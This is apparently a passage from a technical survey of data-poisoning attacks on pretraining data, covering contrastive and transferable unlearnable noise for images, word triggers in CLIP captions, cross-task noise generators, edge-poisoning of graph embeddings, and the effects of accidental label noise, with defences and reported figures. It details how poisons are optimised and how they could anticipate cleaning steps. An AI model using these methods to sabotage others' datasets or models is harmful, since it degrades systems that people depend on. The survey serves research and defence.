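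Simple augmentations counter per-class noise much better than per-image noise. Adding weak random noise, no stronger than the poison, restored accuracy to 90.3% against per-class noise but to only 54.1% against per-image noise. Per-class noise transfers better between algorithms but is easier for a provider to remove, so an attacker has to choose between transferability and durability.

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of availability attacks and defences, retested the per-image noise released by He and colleagues. Without a defence, SimCLR scored 47.3% and MoCo 53.8%, close to the original results. Greyscale conversion barely changed SimCLR's score (46.9%), as expected of noise optimised to survive it. JPEG compression raised accuracy to 66.8%, and UEraser-Lite, a set of stronger augmentations, raised it to 68.4%.

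The best defence in the benchmark was AVATAR, at 83.2% for SimCLR and 83.1% for MoCo. It adds random noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. This tends to remove the poison along with the noise. The provider needs an existing diffusion model trained on unpoisoned images, and so has to trust another upstream model.

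Of the defences, blur has the least consistent results. Wang and colleagues found that a light blur raised SimCLR's accuracy from 48.1% to 79.3% on a related poison that also minimises a contrastive loss. Liu, Backes and Zhang got 80.0% with blur against their own poison. He and colleagues got only 47.8% with the same blur width against their per-image noise. The poisons differ, and the details of the blur may differ too, so a provider would need to test blur before relying on it.

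These figures, including the 85.6% for matrix completion, come from noise that the attacker made without planning for the defence. He et al. had to pass gradients through the victim's normal augmentations to make the attack work at all, and an attacker who expected a particular cleaning step could try to pass gradients through that step too.

This poisoning is easier to detect than a backdoor because a full-strength attack lowers accuracy on ordinary images by tens of percentage points. A provider would see the drop by running a linear probe before release on a small set of trusted, clean images kept out of the training set. The training loss would not reveal the problem, since the noise makes it look better than it should.

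### Newer ways of pre-training

The original experiments used algorithms from 2020 and small convolutional networks, and leading extractors now train differently. The DINO family is the main example. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes the loss of DINOv2, in which a student network learns to match a teacher whose weights trail behind its own:

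$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DINO}} = -\sum_{u\in\mathcal{T}}\;\sum_{v\in\mathcal{S},\,v\neq u} q(u)^{\top}\log p_\theta(v)$$

The teacher assigns a view $u$ of an image to a set of learned prototypes, which act like clusters, and $q(u)$ gives the strength of each assignment. The student has to predict the same assignments from another view $v$ of the image, and its prediction is $p_\theta(v)$. A balancing step spreads the teacher's assignments over all prototypes.

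DINO-style training still rewards agreement between two views of one image, so noise that made them agree would lower the loss. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) tested which components of this training produce meaningful features. The main one was agreement between two large crops of the same image, while agreement between small and large crops added little for the same amount of compute. An attacker whose noise made the two large crops agree would therefore be interfering with the most important component.

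Other features of DINOv2 could make this harder. The noise would have to sort images into balanced clusters as well as match their views. The student also has to predict the teacher's output for hidden patches of the image, and the noise would have to make that task easy too. Neither of the two papers reports a poisoning experiment, so we can only infer from the loss how Contrastive Poisoning would fare against DINOv2. Masked reconstruction, another common method, trains a network to fill in the missing pixels of an image. It doesn't compare views, so the alignment shortcut has no direct equivalent.

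*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) lists untargeted poisoning among the risks when developers of large vision models take curated datasets from anonymous, unvetted sources. Contrastive Poisoning worked best in this situation, where a complete dataset comes from a single source.

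## Poisons for supervised, multimodal and graph pretraining

Someone who poisons a dataset before releasing it cannot control how others will train on it. They may train a classifier with the labels, pre-train an extractor without them, learn from images and captions, or train an object detector. A poison made for one kind of training often fails against another. Per-image noise from Contrastive Poisoning left supervised accuracy almost unchanged, and ordinary unlearnable examples barely affected SimCLR. Several groups have therefore looked for a single poison that works against more kinds of training. In their experiments, they poison the upstream data, the data for each downstream task, or both.

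### Adding class markers to contrastive noise

A supervised network can ignore per-image Contrastive Poisoning because the noise carries no information about the class. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, added a term that sorts the noise by class. Let $\sigma_k$ be the average distance between the noise patterns of class k and their mean, and $d_{kl}$ the distance between the means of classes k and l. For M classes, the extra term is

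$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{l\neq k}\frac{\sigma_k+\sigma_l}{d_{kl}}$$

It is small when the patterns of each class lie close together and far from those of other classes, so that even a linear classifier could read the class from the noise. The attacker adds this term, with a weight λ, to the contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(f_\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S$$

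As in Contrastive Poisoning, the attacker alternates between training the extractor and updating the noise, but also needs a label for every image. The finished noise has a part specific to each image, which helps a contrastive extractor match views of that image, and a part shared by the whole class, which a supervised network can use to identify the class.

On CIFAR-10, noise made with SimCLR lowered supervised accuracy from 93.8% to 10.7% and the accuracy of SimCLR's same-dataset probe from 90.0% to 52.4%. In the same experiments, Contrastive Poisoning lowered probe accuracy further, to 47.8%, but left supervised accuracy at 92.9%. The noise that also protected against supervised training therefore did about five points less damage to the extractor. The gap was larger with MoCo, where probe accuracy was 44.2% under Contrastive Poisoning and 63.4% under this noise. Wang and colleagues found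 that training the head on clean images made little difference to this attack, so the damage is mostly in the extractor.

They also found two weaknesses. UEraser, the set of strong augmentations that *APBench* tested, raised supervised accuracy on the SimCLR version from 10.6% to 92.7%, removing nearly all the benefit of the class markers. The noise also transferred poorly to other contrastive algorithms, with BYOL still reaching 79.5%. For a version made with SimSiam, a contrastive algorithm without negatives, Ren and colleagues measured 35.6% accuracy for a SimSiam victim, but Wang and colleagues measured 81.8%.

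Ren and colleagues tested whether their "transferable" noise works on a second dataset by adding noise made for CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. A supervised network trained on those photographs reached 9.8% accuracy, compared with 27.6% when they reused ordinary unlearnable noise in the same way. An attacker can therefore protect or sabotage new images without making new noise. Because the second dataset was also poisoned, the experiment gives no evidence that a poisoned extractor would fail on clean house numbers.

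### Imitating contrastive training with labels

Wang and colleagues consider a victim who tries supervised training and several contrastive algorithms and keeps the most accurate model, and they judge a poison by that model's accuracy. Generating the poisoning noise with contrastive training is slow because it needs large batches and many passes through the data. So they keep the supervised methods of generating noise, but replace the mild augmentations of supervised training (small shifts and mirror images) with the stronger ones of contrastive training.

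Their reason was an experiment in which they trained a ResNet-18 with labels under the stronger augmentations and computed the contrastive loss at each checkpoint. The contrastive loss fell along with the supervised loss, although the network never trained on it. A simplified case shows why. Let the extractor g produce vectors of length 1, and let the head h be a linear layer with an invertible weight matrix whose smallest singular value, the least factor by which it stretches any vector, is $\sigma_n$. For two augmentations π and τ of an image x,

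$$g(\pi(x))^{\top}g(\tau(x)) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\,\big\|h(g(\pi(x)))-h(g(\tau(x)))\big\|^2$$

If the classifier gives both views nearly the correct output, the two outputs are close and the right-hand side is close to 1. The features of the two views must then be similar, which is the alignment that contrastive training rewards. The case for the method still rests mainly on its results, because this argument has two limitations. It assumes equal numbers of features and classes, whereas a ResNet-18 has 512 features for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It also gives only a loose limit on the contrastive loss, because labels contain little information about how far apart different images should be.

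The first attack, Augmented Unlearnable Examples (AUE), looks for noise that makes classification easy under the stronger augmentations:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}(\pi(x+\delta(x,y)),\,y;\,f)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}$ is the supervised loss and y is the label. The attacker alternates 60 times between one pass that trains the classifier f and one pass that updates the noise. The second attack, Augmented Adversarial Poisoning (AAP), makes the same change to adversarial poisoning, with $f^*$ as the classifier trained on clean images. A targeted version pushes each image towards the next class on the list, and an untargeted version simply raises the loss for the correct class:

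$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}(\pi(x+\delta),\,y+1;\,f^*)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}(\pi(x+\delta),\,y;\,f^*)\big]$$

Both attacks need every image and its label, but the attacker doesn't have to know the victim's algorithm or network. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. In the contrastive columns, the head was also trained on poisoned images.

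| Poison | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples, made with MoCo | 10.1 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 9.5 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 9.6 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 |
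| AAP, targeted | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the victim's best model reaches 35.5% accuracy against untargeted AAP, compared with 44.0% against ordinary untargeted adversarial poisoning, which was already fairly effective. The stronger augmentations in AAP therefore improved the attack, but they also made it weaker against supervised training.

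The advantage is larger on datasets with bigger images. On Mini-ImageNet, a hundred-class set of 84-pixel images, SimCLR reached 55.3% accuracy with clean data, 46.2% with Transferable Unlearnable Examples and 15.0% with AUE. On ImageNet-100, no algorithm in the comparison exceeded 7.5% accuracy when trained on data poisoned with AUE. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of FixMatch, which combines a few labelled images with unlabelled ones, fell from 95.7% to 30.0% with AUE and to 18.7% with targeted AAP.

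The new attacks are also faster. On one graphics processor, AUE took 2.7 hours for CIFAR-10 and AAP took 2.2, compared with 8.5 for Transferable Unlearnable Examples and 48 for Contrastive Poisoning.

Most of AUE's effect came from greyscale conversion. When Wang and colleagues strengthened only that augmentation, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 58.7%. Strengthening only the colour changes lowered it to 79.4%, while strengthening only cropping weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 88.7%. This makes sense if the original noise relied on colour differences that greyscale conversion erases. In targeted AAP, however, cropping mattered most and greyscale hardly mattered, so the same augmentations evidently help the two attacks in different ways.

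AUE and AAP do less damage upstream than the table suggests, because a head trained on clean images recovers part of the lost accuracy, as it does with ordinary adversarial poisoning. A small amount of clean training data also weakens the attacks on supervised training. When 5% of CIFAR-10 was left clean, supervised accuracy rose from 18.9% to 75.6% under AUE and from 9.2% to 82.1% under targeted AAP.

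### Images with captions

Many widely used extractors learn from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known example, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, using matching image-caption pairs as positives and mismatched pairs as negatives. Others often reuse the image encoder as a frozen feature extractor.

Captioned images have no class labels, so an attacker cannot simply attach one marker to each class. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, explain that captions also differ widely from each other, so noise that matches an image to its caption has a different target for almost every image. They therefore changed the captions as well, by putting three or five chosen words, the trigger, in front of each one. Their attack, multi-step error minimisation, solves

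$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_{f}\;\mathcal{L}(f;\,I+\delta,\;T\oplus t)\Big]$$

where I is an image, T its caption, t the trigger and $T\oplus t$ the caption with the trigger added. The attacker repeatedly trains a CLIP model f, adjusts the image noise by small gradient steps within 8/255, and replaces words in the trigger. Words cannot change gradually, so the attacker estimates the effect of each replacement. If a trigger word has the vector $e$, swapping it for a word with the vector $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

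$$(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

The attacker collects the words with the lowest estimates, tries combinations of them on real batches and keeps the best combination. While adjusting the image noise, the attacker shuffles the captions in the batch but keeps each image paired with its own trigger. This ties the noise to the trigger rather than to the rest of the caption.

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on the poisoned pairs, which makes this an upstream attack. They then used each model to rank all test captions by similarity to each clean test image. The table shows how often a correct caption was in the top ten, and the median rank of the correct captions.

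| Training data | Flickr30k, top ten | Flickr30k, median rank | MS-COCO, top ten | MS-COCO, median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 12 | 65.1% | 5 |
| Image noise only | 9.6% | 197 | 1.7% | 1,213 |
| Image noise and five-word trigger | 3.9% | 445 | 0.8% | 1,883 |
| Random ranking | 1.0% | 711 | 0.2% | 3,419 |

The trigger made a large difference on Flickr30k, which has 29,000 training images. On MS-COCO, which has about 83,000, image noise alone already destroyed most of the model's ability to find captions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to captions lying closer together in a larger dataset. In both experiments the attacker poisoned every training pair, and both datasets are far smaller than the hundreds of millions of pairs used to train the original CLIP.

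The poison also worked across architectures. Noise and triggers made with a ResNet-50 raised the median rank on Flickr30k from 9 to 343 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. But retrieval depends on both the image and text encoders, so a model may fail to match images with text even if its image features still separate classes well. Only a linear probe on the image encoder could measure how much accuracy a downstream classifier would lose.

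The trigger is easy to see. One poisoned caption begins with "Conde matsu grinding" before describing a man and two dogs in the snow. When Liu and colleagues restricted the trigger to words scored as natural by a language model, the median rank on Flickr30k fell from 412 to 365 for a three-word trigger, which means the attack was somewhat weaker. They acknowledge that data collectors could remove unnatural words.

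They also tested the poison downstream, by using it to fine-tune pre-trained CLIP models to link faces with names. Fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, including the feature extractor's. A pre-trained ResNet-50 model placed the right name in its top ten 80.7% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 6.7% after poisoned fine-tuning. For a pre-trained vision transformer, the figures were 94.0% and 93.3%. The same type of transformer had been vulnerable when trained from scratch, so a poison that works against new models may not work against pre-trained ones. Later work, such as *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), addresses the fine-tuning of large vision-language models.

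### One noise generator for many tasks

A victim may also use the images for something other than classification. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, trained a network G, the generator, to produce noise for any image it receives:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\tanh(G(x))$$

The tanh function keeps each change within the bound ε. For each known task, such as segmentation (outlining the objects in an image), a surrogate model learns the task from noisy images. The generator learns to minimize that model's loss, as in the original method for unlearnable examples.

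A generator trained in this way can overfit to its training tasks. Qu and colleagues therefore simulate one training step on task a, with loss $L_a$, and check whether it also helps on a different task b. The update to the generator is

$$G \leftarrow G-\beta\Big(\nabla L_a(G)+\nabla_G L_b\big(G-\alpha\nabla L_a(G)\big)+R(G)\Big)$$

where α and β are step sizes. The middle term favours changes that carry over from one task to the other. R is a further gradient that steers the generator towards weights where small changes do not affect the loss much, which should make it more reliable on unfamiliar images. Training took about 32 hours on four graphics processors. Afterwards, the generator needs only one pass per image and no labels.

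After training on six kinds of segmentation, the generator also worked on tasks it had not seen. In Taskonomy, a dataset with labels for many tasks, it lowered scene-recognition accuracy from 71.0% to 45.2%. UnSeg, an earlier generator for segmentation data, lowered it only to 68.9%. When the new generator's training included segmentation, object detection and human poses, accuracy fell to 33.0%.

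For each task, Qu and colleagues use this attack to add noise to the task's own training images, then train a model on them and test it on clean images. They show that one generator can spoil many training sets. Showing that one poisoned extractor can spoil many tasks would take transfer probes like those He and colleagues ran for Contrastive Poisoning.

### Attacking node embeddings without a downstream task

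The idea of degrading a general representation appeared earlier in research on graphs. A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as scientific papers and their citations. A node-embedding method learns a list of numbers for every node from the edges alone, without labels. People then use these numbers as features for tasks such as classifying nodes or predicting missing edges. DeepWalk, a popular method, takes random walks through the graph and gives similar features to nodes that often appear near each other on the walks.

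DeepWalk's upstream data is the graph, which includes the test nodes, unlike in image experiments, where test inputs are separate from the upstream data. The test nodes have to be in the graph when DeepWalk runs because it has no extractor that can process a new, clean node later. Poisoned edges therefore affect their features directly.

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, attacked DeepWalk's ability to distinguish linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. Given the test pairs, they added edges elsewhere in the graph to make the linked pairs less similar and the unlinked pairs more similar. On the citation network Cora, 300 added edges lowered DeepWalk's average precision, which measures how well it ranks linked pairs above unlinked ones, from 0.917 to 0.503. The test had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so a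 random ranking would score about 0.5. Adding 300 random edges had no effect, and deleting 300 well-chosen edges lowered the score only to 0.835. The damage was severe for so few changes, but the attacker knew the test pairs in advance.

In a case study of a co-author network, Sun and colleagues found that 39 of the first 40 edges the attack added joined a machine-learning researcher to a security researcher, whereas only 3.6% of the real edges crossed between the two fields. The attack blurred the boundary between communities, which is the kind of structure embeddings are supposed to capture.

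Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, dropped the chosen test and attacked the embedding as a whole. They wanted the graph on which DeepWalk would have the highest loss even after the best possible training. Simulating random walks for every candidate graph would be far too slow, so they used an earlier result that DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing a matrix. Let A record the edges, with a 1 for each linked pair, and let D hold each node's degree, its number of edges. The matrix is $\log(\max(M,1))$, where

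$$M=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^{r}\Big)D^{-1},\qquad P=D^{-1}A$$

An entry of $P^r$ is the probability that a walk from one node reaches another in exactly r steps. T is the longest distance that DeepWalk considers, b is its number of negative samples, and vol(A) is the sum of all entries of A. An entry of M is therefore large when short walks connect two nodes unusually often. DeepWalk has only K numbers per node to describe this matrix. The best description keeps the K largest singular values, so the remaining ones give the loss:

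$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The attacker now has to find edges that make the matrix hard to compress. Recomputing its singular values for every possible edge would still take too long, and Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate the change from eigenvalues instead. They start from vectors u and numbers λ that satisfy $Au=\lambda Du$. Adding or removing the edge between nodes i and j changes only one connection and two degrees, and shifts each eigenvalue by approximately

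$$\Delta\lambda = \Delta w\,\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big)$$

where Δw is 1 for an added edge and −1 for a removed one. The product $u_iu_j$ is the effect of the connection itself, and the squared terms are the effect of the changed degrees. The new eigenvalues give upper bounds on the singular values, and from those the attacker estimates the loss, leaving out the logarithm. The attacker scores each candidate edge in this way and changes the ones with the highest scores. On Cora, the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for a simpler gradient method, and they took seconds to compute.

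Removing 6.3% of Cora's edges lowered DeepWalk's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5.2% in node classification. On the citation network Citeseer, removing 13.6% of the edges lowered it by 9.7%, compared with 2.2% for removing the most central edges. In a network of political blogs, adding 6% more edges lowered it by over 23%. The poisoning also harmed other methods. On the same poisoned Citeseer graph, a graph convolutional network, which trains with labels and combines each node's attributes with those of its neighbours, lost 8.6%.

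For link prediction, Bojchevski and Günnemann used a separate version of their attack that targeted chosen pairs of nodes, as the attack of Sun and colleagues did. Changing about 12.5% of the edges lowered performance on Cora by almost 10%. Their evidence for general damage therefore comes from the node classification results.

### Raising the contrastive loss of a graph

Graph contrastive learning applies the principle of SimCLR to nodes. It makes two altered versions of the graph by randomly deleting edges and hiding node attributes, and trains an encoder to give the same node similar features in both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, look for a poisoned graph $\hat{A}$ that keeps the contrastive loss high after training:

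$$\max_{\hat{A}}\;\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta'};\hat{A})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta'=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta;\hat{A})$$

The attacker trains the encoder and computes how the loss would respond to a change in each possible edge. If one version of the graph contains an edge and the other lacks it by chance, the two versions give that edge misleadingly large gradients with opposite signs. The attacker adds the gradients from both versions so that these misleading values largely cancel, and repeats this for several random pairs of versions. Then the attacker changes the single edge that is predicted to increase the loss most, retrains the encoder and starts again. Cora has 5,278 edges in this experiment, so a budget of 10% means 527 rounds of training.

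Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with Bojchevski and Günnemann's on the same contrastive method. The table reports node classification as percentage accuracy. It reports link prediction as the probability that the model ranks a real edge above an absent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Graph | Attack | Node classification with 1%, 5% and 10% of edges changed | Link prediction with 1%, 5% and 10% of edges changed |
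|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Zhang and colleagues | 73.2, 71.9, 68.1 | 0.901, 0.874, 0.842 |
| Cora | Bojchevski and Günnemann | 74.9, 77.1, 76.7 | 0.916, 0.910, 0.910 |
| CiteSeer | Zhang and colleagues | 63.7, 59.1, 53.7 | 0.911, 0.891, 0.861 |
| CiteSeer | Bojchevski and Günnemann | 64.4, 64.5, 66.1 | 0.924, 0.917, 0.920 |
| Political blogs | Zhang and colleagues | 80.9, 79.4, 77.3 | 0.858, 0.860, 0.856 |
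| Political blogs | Bojchevski and Günnemann | 81.9, 80.4, 78.9 | 0.859, 0.854, 0.859 |

The comparison has no unpoisoned baseline, so the effect can only be judged by how results change as the attack budget grows. When the newer attack's budget rose from 1% to 10%, classification accuracy fell by 5.0 points on Cora, 10.0 on CiteSeer and 3.6 on the political blogs. Link prediction also got worse on both citation networks, but not on the blogs. The older attack had little effect on contrastive learning on the citation networks, which suggests that its edges mainly harm random-walk methods and related ones.

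An attacker with labels can do more damage to the task those labels describe. Metattack, which uses labels, lowered node classification on CiteSeer to 29.5% by changing 10% of the edges. But the link prediction score after Metattack was 0.854, about the same as after the label-free attack, so labels were of little extra use here to an attacker who doesn't know the downstream task.

### Lowering the training loss or raising it

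Most of the image attacks, including Contrastive Poisoning, Transferable Unlearnable Examples, AUE and the attack on captioned images, lower the victim's training loss by planting a shortcut that is absent from clean test images. The 2022 graph attack instead adds or removes edges so that even a well-trained encoder has a high loss, and the attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann has the same aim for DeepWalk. A planted shortcut would probably work less well on these graphs, because the poisoned edges remain in the graph when the test nodes' features are computed.

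Untargeted AAP alters images to raise the loss of a fixed classifier trained on clean images. The victim trains a new model on the altered images, and that model can still fit them. In the graph attack, the attacker retrains the model after every change, so each chosen edge has to keep the loss high for a model that has already adapted to the earlier ones.

The attackers also need different kinds of access. The image attacks change every image slightly. The graph attacks change about a tenth of the edges at most, but the attacker has to see the whole graph to choose them. Bojchevski and Günnemann still damaged the embeddings when half of Cora's nodes were off limits, though less than without that restriction. Graph size is a harder limit for Zhang and colleagues' attack, because it computes a gradient for every possible pair of nodes. Their largest graph had 3,327 nodes, which gives an adjacency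 matrix with about 11 million entries. A social network with a million users would have a trillion entries, and they suggest that an attacker could then consider only the part of the graph within reach.

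## What accidental errors in pretraining data do to downstream accuracy

Large pre-training datasets contain accidental errors. People who label images confuse similar classes, web crawlers pair photographs with unrelated captions, and cameras add noise. The effects of these errors provide a baseline for judging deliberate attacks. Pre-training with a few per cent of wrong labels can slightly improve an extractor's accuracy on many downstream tasks, but it lowers accuracy when the test images differ in style from the images used to train the head.

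### Wrong labels and swapped captions

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) corrupted two datasets and pre-trained a ResNet-50 on each. In ImageNet-1K, they replaced labels with random labels from the other classes. In YFCC15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, they swapped captions between images, and they trained on this dataset using CLIP's method. They corrupted 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the examples and kept all the downstream data clean.

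They tested transfer in two ways. For the in-domain tests, they trained and tested each head on images from the same dataset, using 14 datasets that range from flowers and cars to satellite images. For the out-of-domain tests, they changed the style of the images between training and testing. For example, a head trained on photographs from the DomainNet collection had to recognise the same 345 kinds of object in sketches, paintings and clip art. "In-domain" means that the head's training and test images match each other, though they need not resemble the upstream data.

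The same group repeated the experiments with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and with 12 million more captioned images. *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports each network's accuracy on ImageNet. The networks pre-trained on captions had no ImageNet labels, so each prediction was the class whose name best matched the image.

| Wrong labels or captions | ResNet-50, labels | ViT-B/16, labels | ResNet-50, captions | ViT-B/16, captions |
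|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 | 78.7 | 32.6 | 45.4 |
| 5% | 79.2 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 44.1 |
| 10% | 78.6 | 77.2 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| 20% | 76.3 | 74.7 | 27.7 | 40.5 |
| 30% | 73.1 | 68.1 | 26.5 | 38.6 |

On this measure, even a small share of errors does harm, and wrong labels hurt the transformer more than the ResNet-50. For in-domain transfer, however, average accuracy over the 14 datasets rose slightly when 5% or 10% of the supervision was wrong, and fell with more noise. With a head made only of linear layers and trained with the penalties of NMTune, a repair method described below, the ImageNet extractors averaged 73.8% with clean labels, 74.2% with 5% noise and 73.4% with 10%. The caption-trained extractors averaged 65.6%, 66.1% and 65.5%. The pattern recurred across datasets, architectures and both kinds of pre-training, which makes it more meaningful than a half-point gain in one experiment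 would be. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that slight corruption also made the pictures from image generators better and more varied.

Out-of-domain accuracy fell as soon as noise appeared in the pretraining data and kept falling as the noise increased. The extractor pretrained with 5% noise did better in-domain but worse out-of-domain. Choosing between extractors by an in-domain linear probe could therefore favor the one that is less accurate after a change of style.

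Retraining more of the network reduces the effect of upstream errors, a benefit that users don't get if they keep the extractor frozen. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with LoRA, which adds small trainable modules inside a frozen network, and with full fine-tuning as they had with a linear probe, but the differences were smaller. After full fine-tuning, the differences were no longer prominent for the ResNet-50, but a significant gap remained for the transformer. In object detection, where most of the training took place in new layers, 5% noise changed one standard detector's average precision from 38.5 to 38.6, and 30% noise lowered it to 37.9. *Good Enough?* (2025), a study of medical image segmentation, likewise found that poor pre-training labels hardly reduced the benefit of pre-training once the whole model had trained on the target data.

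### What noise does to the singular values of the features

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the features. They passed M downstream images through an extractor and stacked the features into a matrix F, with one row per image and one column for each of the D features. A singular value decomposition of F finds D directions in feature space, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_D$ measure the strength of the features along each. The features lie mostly along a few directions if a few singular values are much larger than the rest, and spread over many if the values are similar.

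Two quantities summarise this spread. Singular value entropy (SVE) measures how evenly strength is distributed over all the patterns, and the largest singular value ratio (LSVR) depends only on the share of the strongest one:

$$\mathrm{SVE}=-\sum_{i=1}^{D}p_i\log p_i,\qquad \mathrm{LSVR}=-\log p_1,\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If the singular values are 4, 1 and 1, their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the SVE is about 0.87 and the LSVR is −log(2/3), or about 0.41. If the values are 2, 2 and 2, each share is 1/3, and the SVE and LSVR both equal log 3, or about 1.10. The name LSVR is misleading because the minus sign makes the LSVR larger when the largest singular value has a smaller share.

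As the noise increased, the largest singular value shrank and the rest of the distribution became flatter. By the formulas, both quantities rise. (Chen and colleagues write in their analysis that LSVR increases with noise, but in a figure caption that it drops. Only an increase agrees with the formula and with the shrinking largest value.)

They propose a separate explanation for each finding. To fit some wrong labels, the extractor has to use more directions of its feature space. At first these extra directions also capture useful distinctions between images, which helps in-domain tasks, but with more noise they mostly store the errors. Out-of-domain accuracy falls because the strongest pattern, which they believe transfers best between styles, makes up a smaller share of the features.

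A consistent negative correlation between LSVR and accuracy supports the out-of-domain part. The evidence for the in-domain part is weaker because SVE keeps rising while accuracy first rises and then falls, so a high SVE can accompany either a good or a bad extractor. Replacing the linear head with a small neural network also generally raised accuracy, even though the transformed features often had a lower SVE. The spectrum describes how noise changes the features, but does not establish that this change causes the gain or loss in accuracy.

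### Noise in the images or text

Contrastive learning on images alone doesn't use labels or captions, so errors in them cannot affect it, but noise in the images can. Two views of a noisy photograph share its noise, so the extractor can learn to match them by that noise, which is an accidental version of the shortcut in Contrastive Poisoning.

Van Assel and colleagues analysed this case in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), using a linear model with Gaussian noise. They asked when training on noisy data leads to the same solution as training on clean data. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance that ordinary augmentations add in a noise direction i, and $\gamma_i$ the variance of the noise itself. Suppose the provider also adds fresh noise of the same kind to each view, scaled by α. With unlimited data, training recovers the clean solution exactly when every noise direction satisfies

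$$\frac{\lambda_i+\alpha^2\gamma_i}{\gamma_i}\;>\;\max_k\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k}$$

where k runs over the signal directions, the ones that carry content, and $s_k$ is the variance of the signal in direction k. Relative to what is in the data, the augmentations must disturb the noise more than they disturb any part of the signal. Otherwise the noise is among the most stable things that the two views share. The size of the dataset does not appear in the condition, so collecting more images with the same noise cannot solve the problem.

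Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, applied this result to images whose noise the user cannot describe in advance. Their method estimates the clean image with an existing denoiser, then adds independent noise to each view on a brightness scale transformed so that the noise is about equally strong in dark and bright areas. They tested it by training linear heads to recognise seven stages of the cell cycle in 32,266 fluorescence images of single cells with real sensor noise. SimCLR's accuracy was 46.9% with ordinary views, 47.3% with denoising alone and 75.5% with the new views. This supports the idea that noise shared between views was the problem, although the added noise might also help by acting as an extra augmentation.

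Some algorithms are less sensitive. On the same cells, a later version of MoCo scored 71.5% with ordinary views. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pre-trained DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K with Gaussian noise in every image. Probe accuracy on clean test images fell from 79.0% to 74.1% when the noise had a standard deviation of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, and to 61.6% at a standard deviation of 255, which made many pictures practically unrecognisable. Longer training also helped. On ImageNet-100 with a standard deviation of 100, training and testing on noisy images gave accuracy 18.7 points lower than training and testing on clean images after 200 passes through the data, but 9.8 points lower after 1,000.

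Text pre-training can tolerate even more random corruption. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pre-trained the language model GPT-2 on data that included meaningless sequences of tokens (the word fragments that such models process). Linear probes on four text-classification tasks averaged 71.2% with clean data and 71.3% when a fifth of the data was noise. They argue that because gibberish almost never resembles real text, the model can learn to handle the two separately.

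### Why equal percentages do not mean equal corruption

The effect of corrupting 20% of the data can depend heavily on the kind of corruption. In the label experiments, 20% noise lowered the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 3.7 points. Contrastive Poisoning in 20% of the CIFAR-10 images did no more harm than removing those images. In every image, it roughly halved accuracy, while random noise of the same size had little effect. Neither kind of corruption is always worse, and we cannot use the results for one to set an upper limit on the harm from the other.

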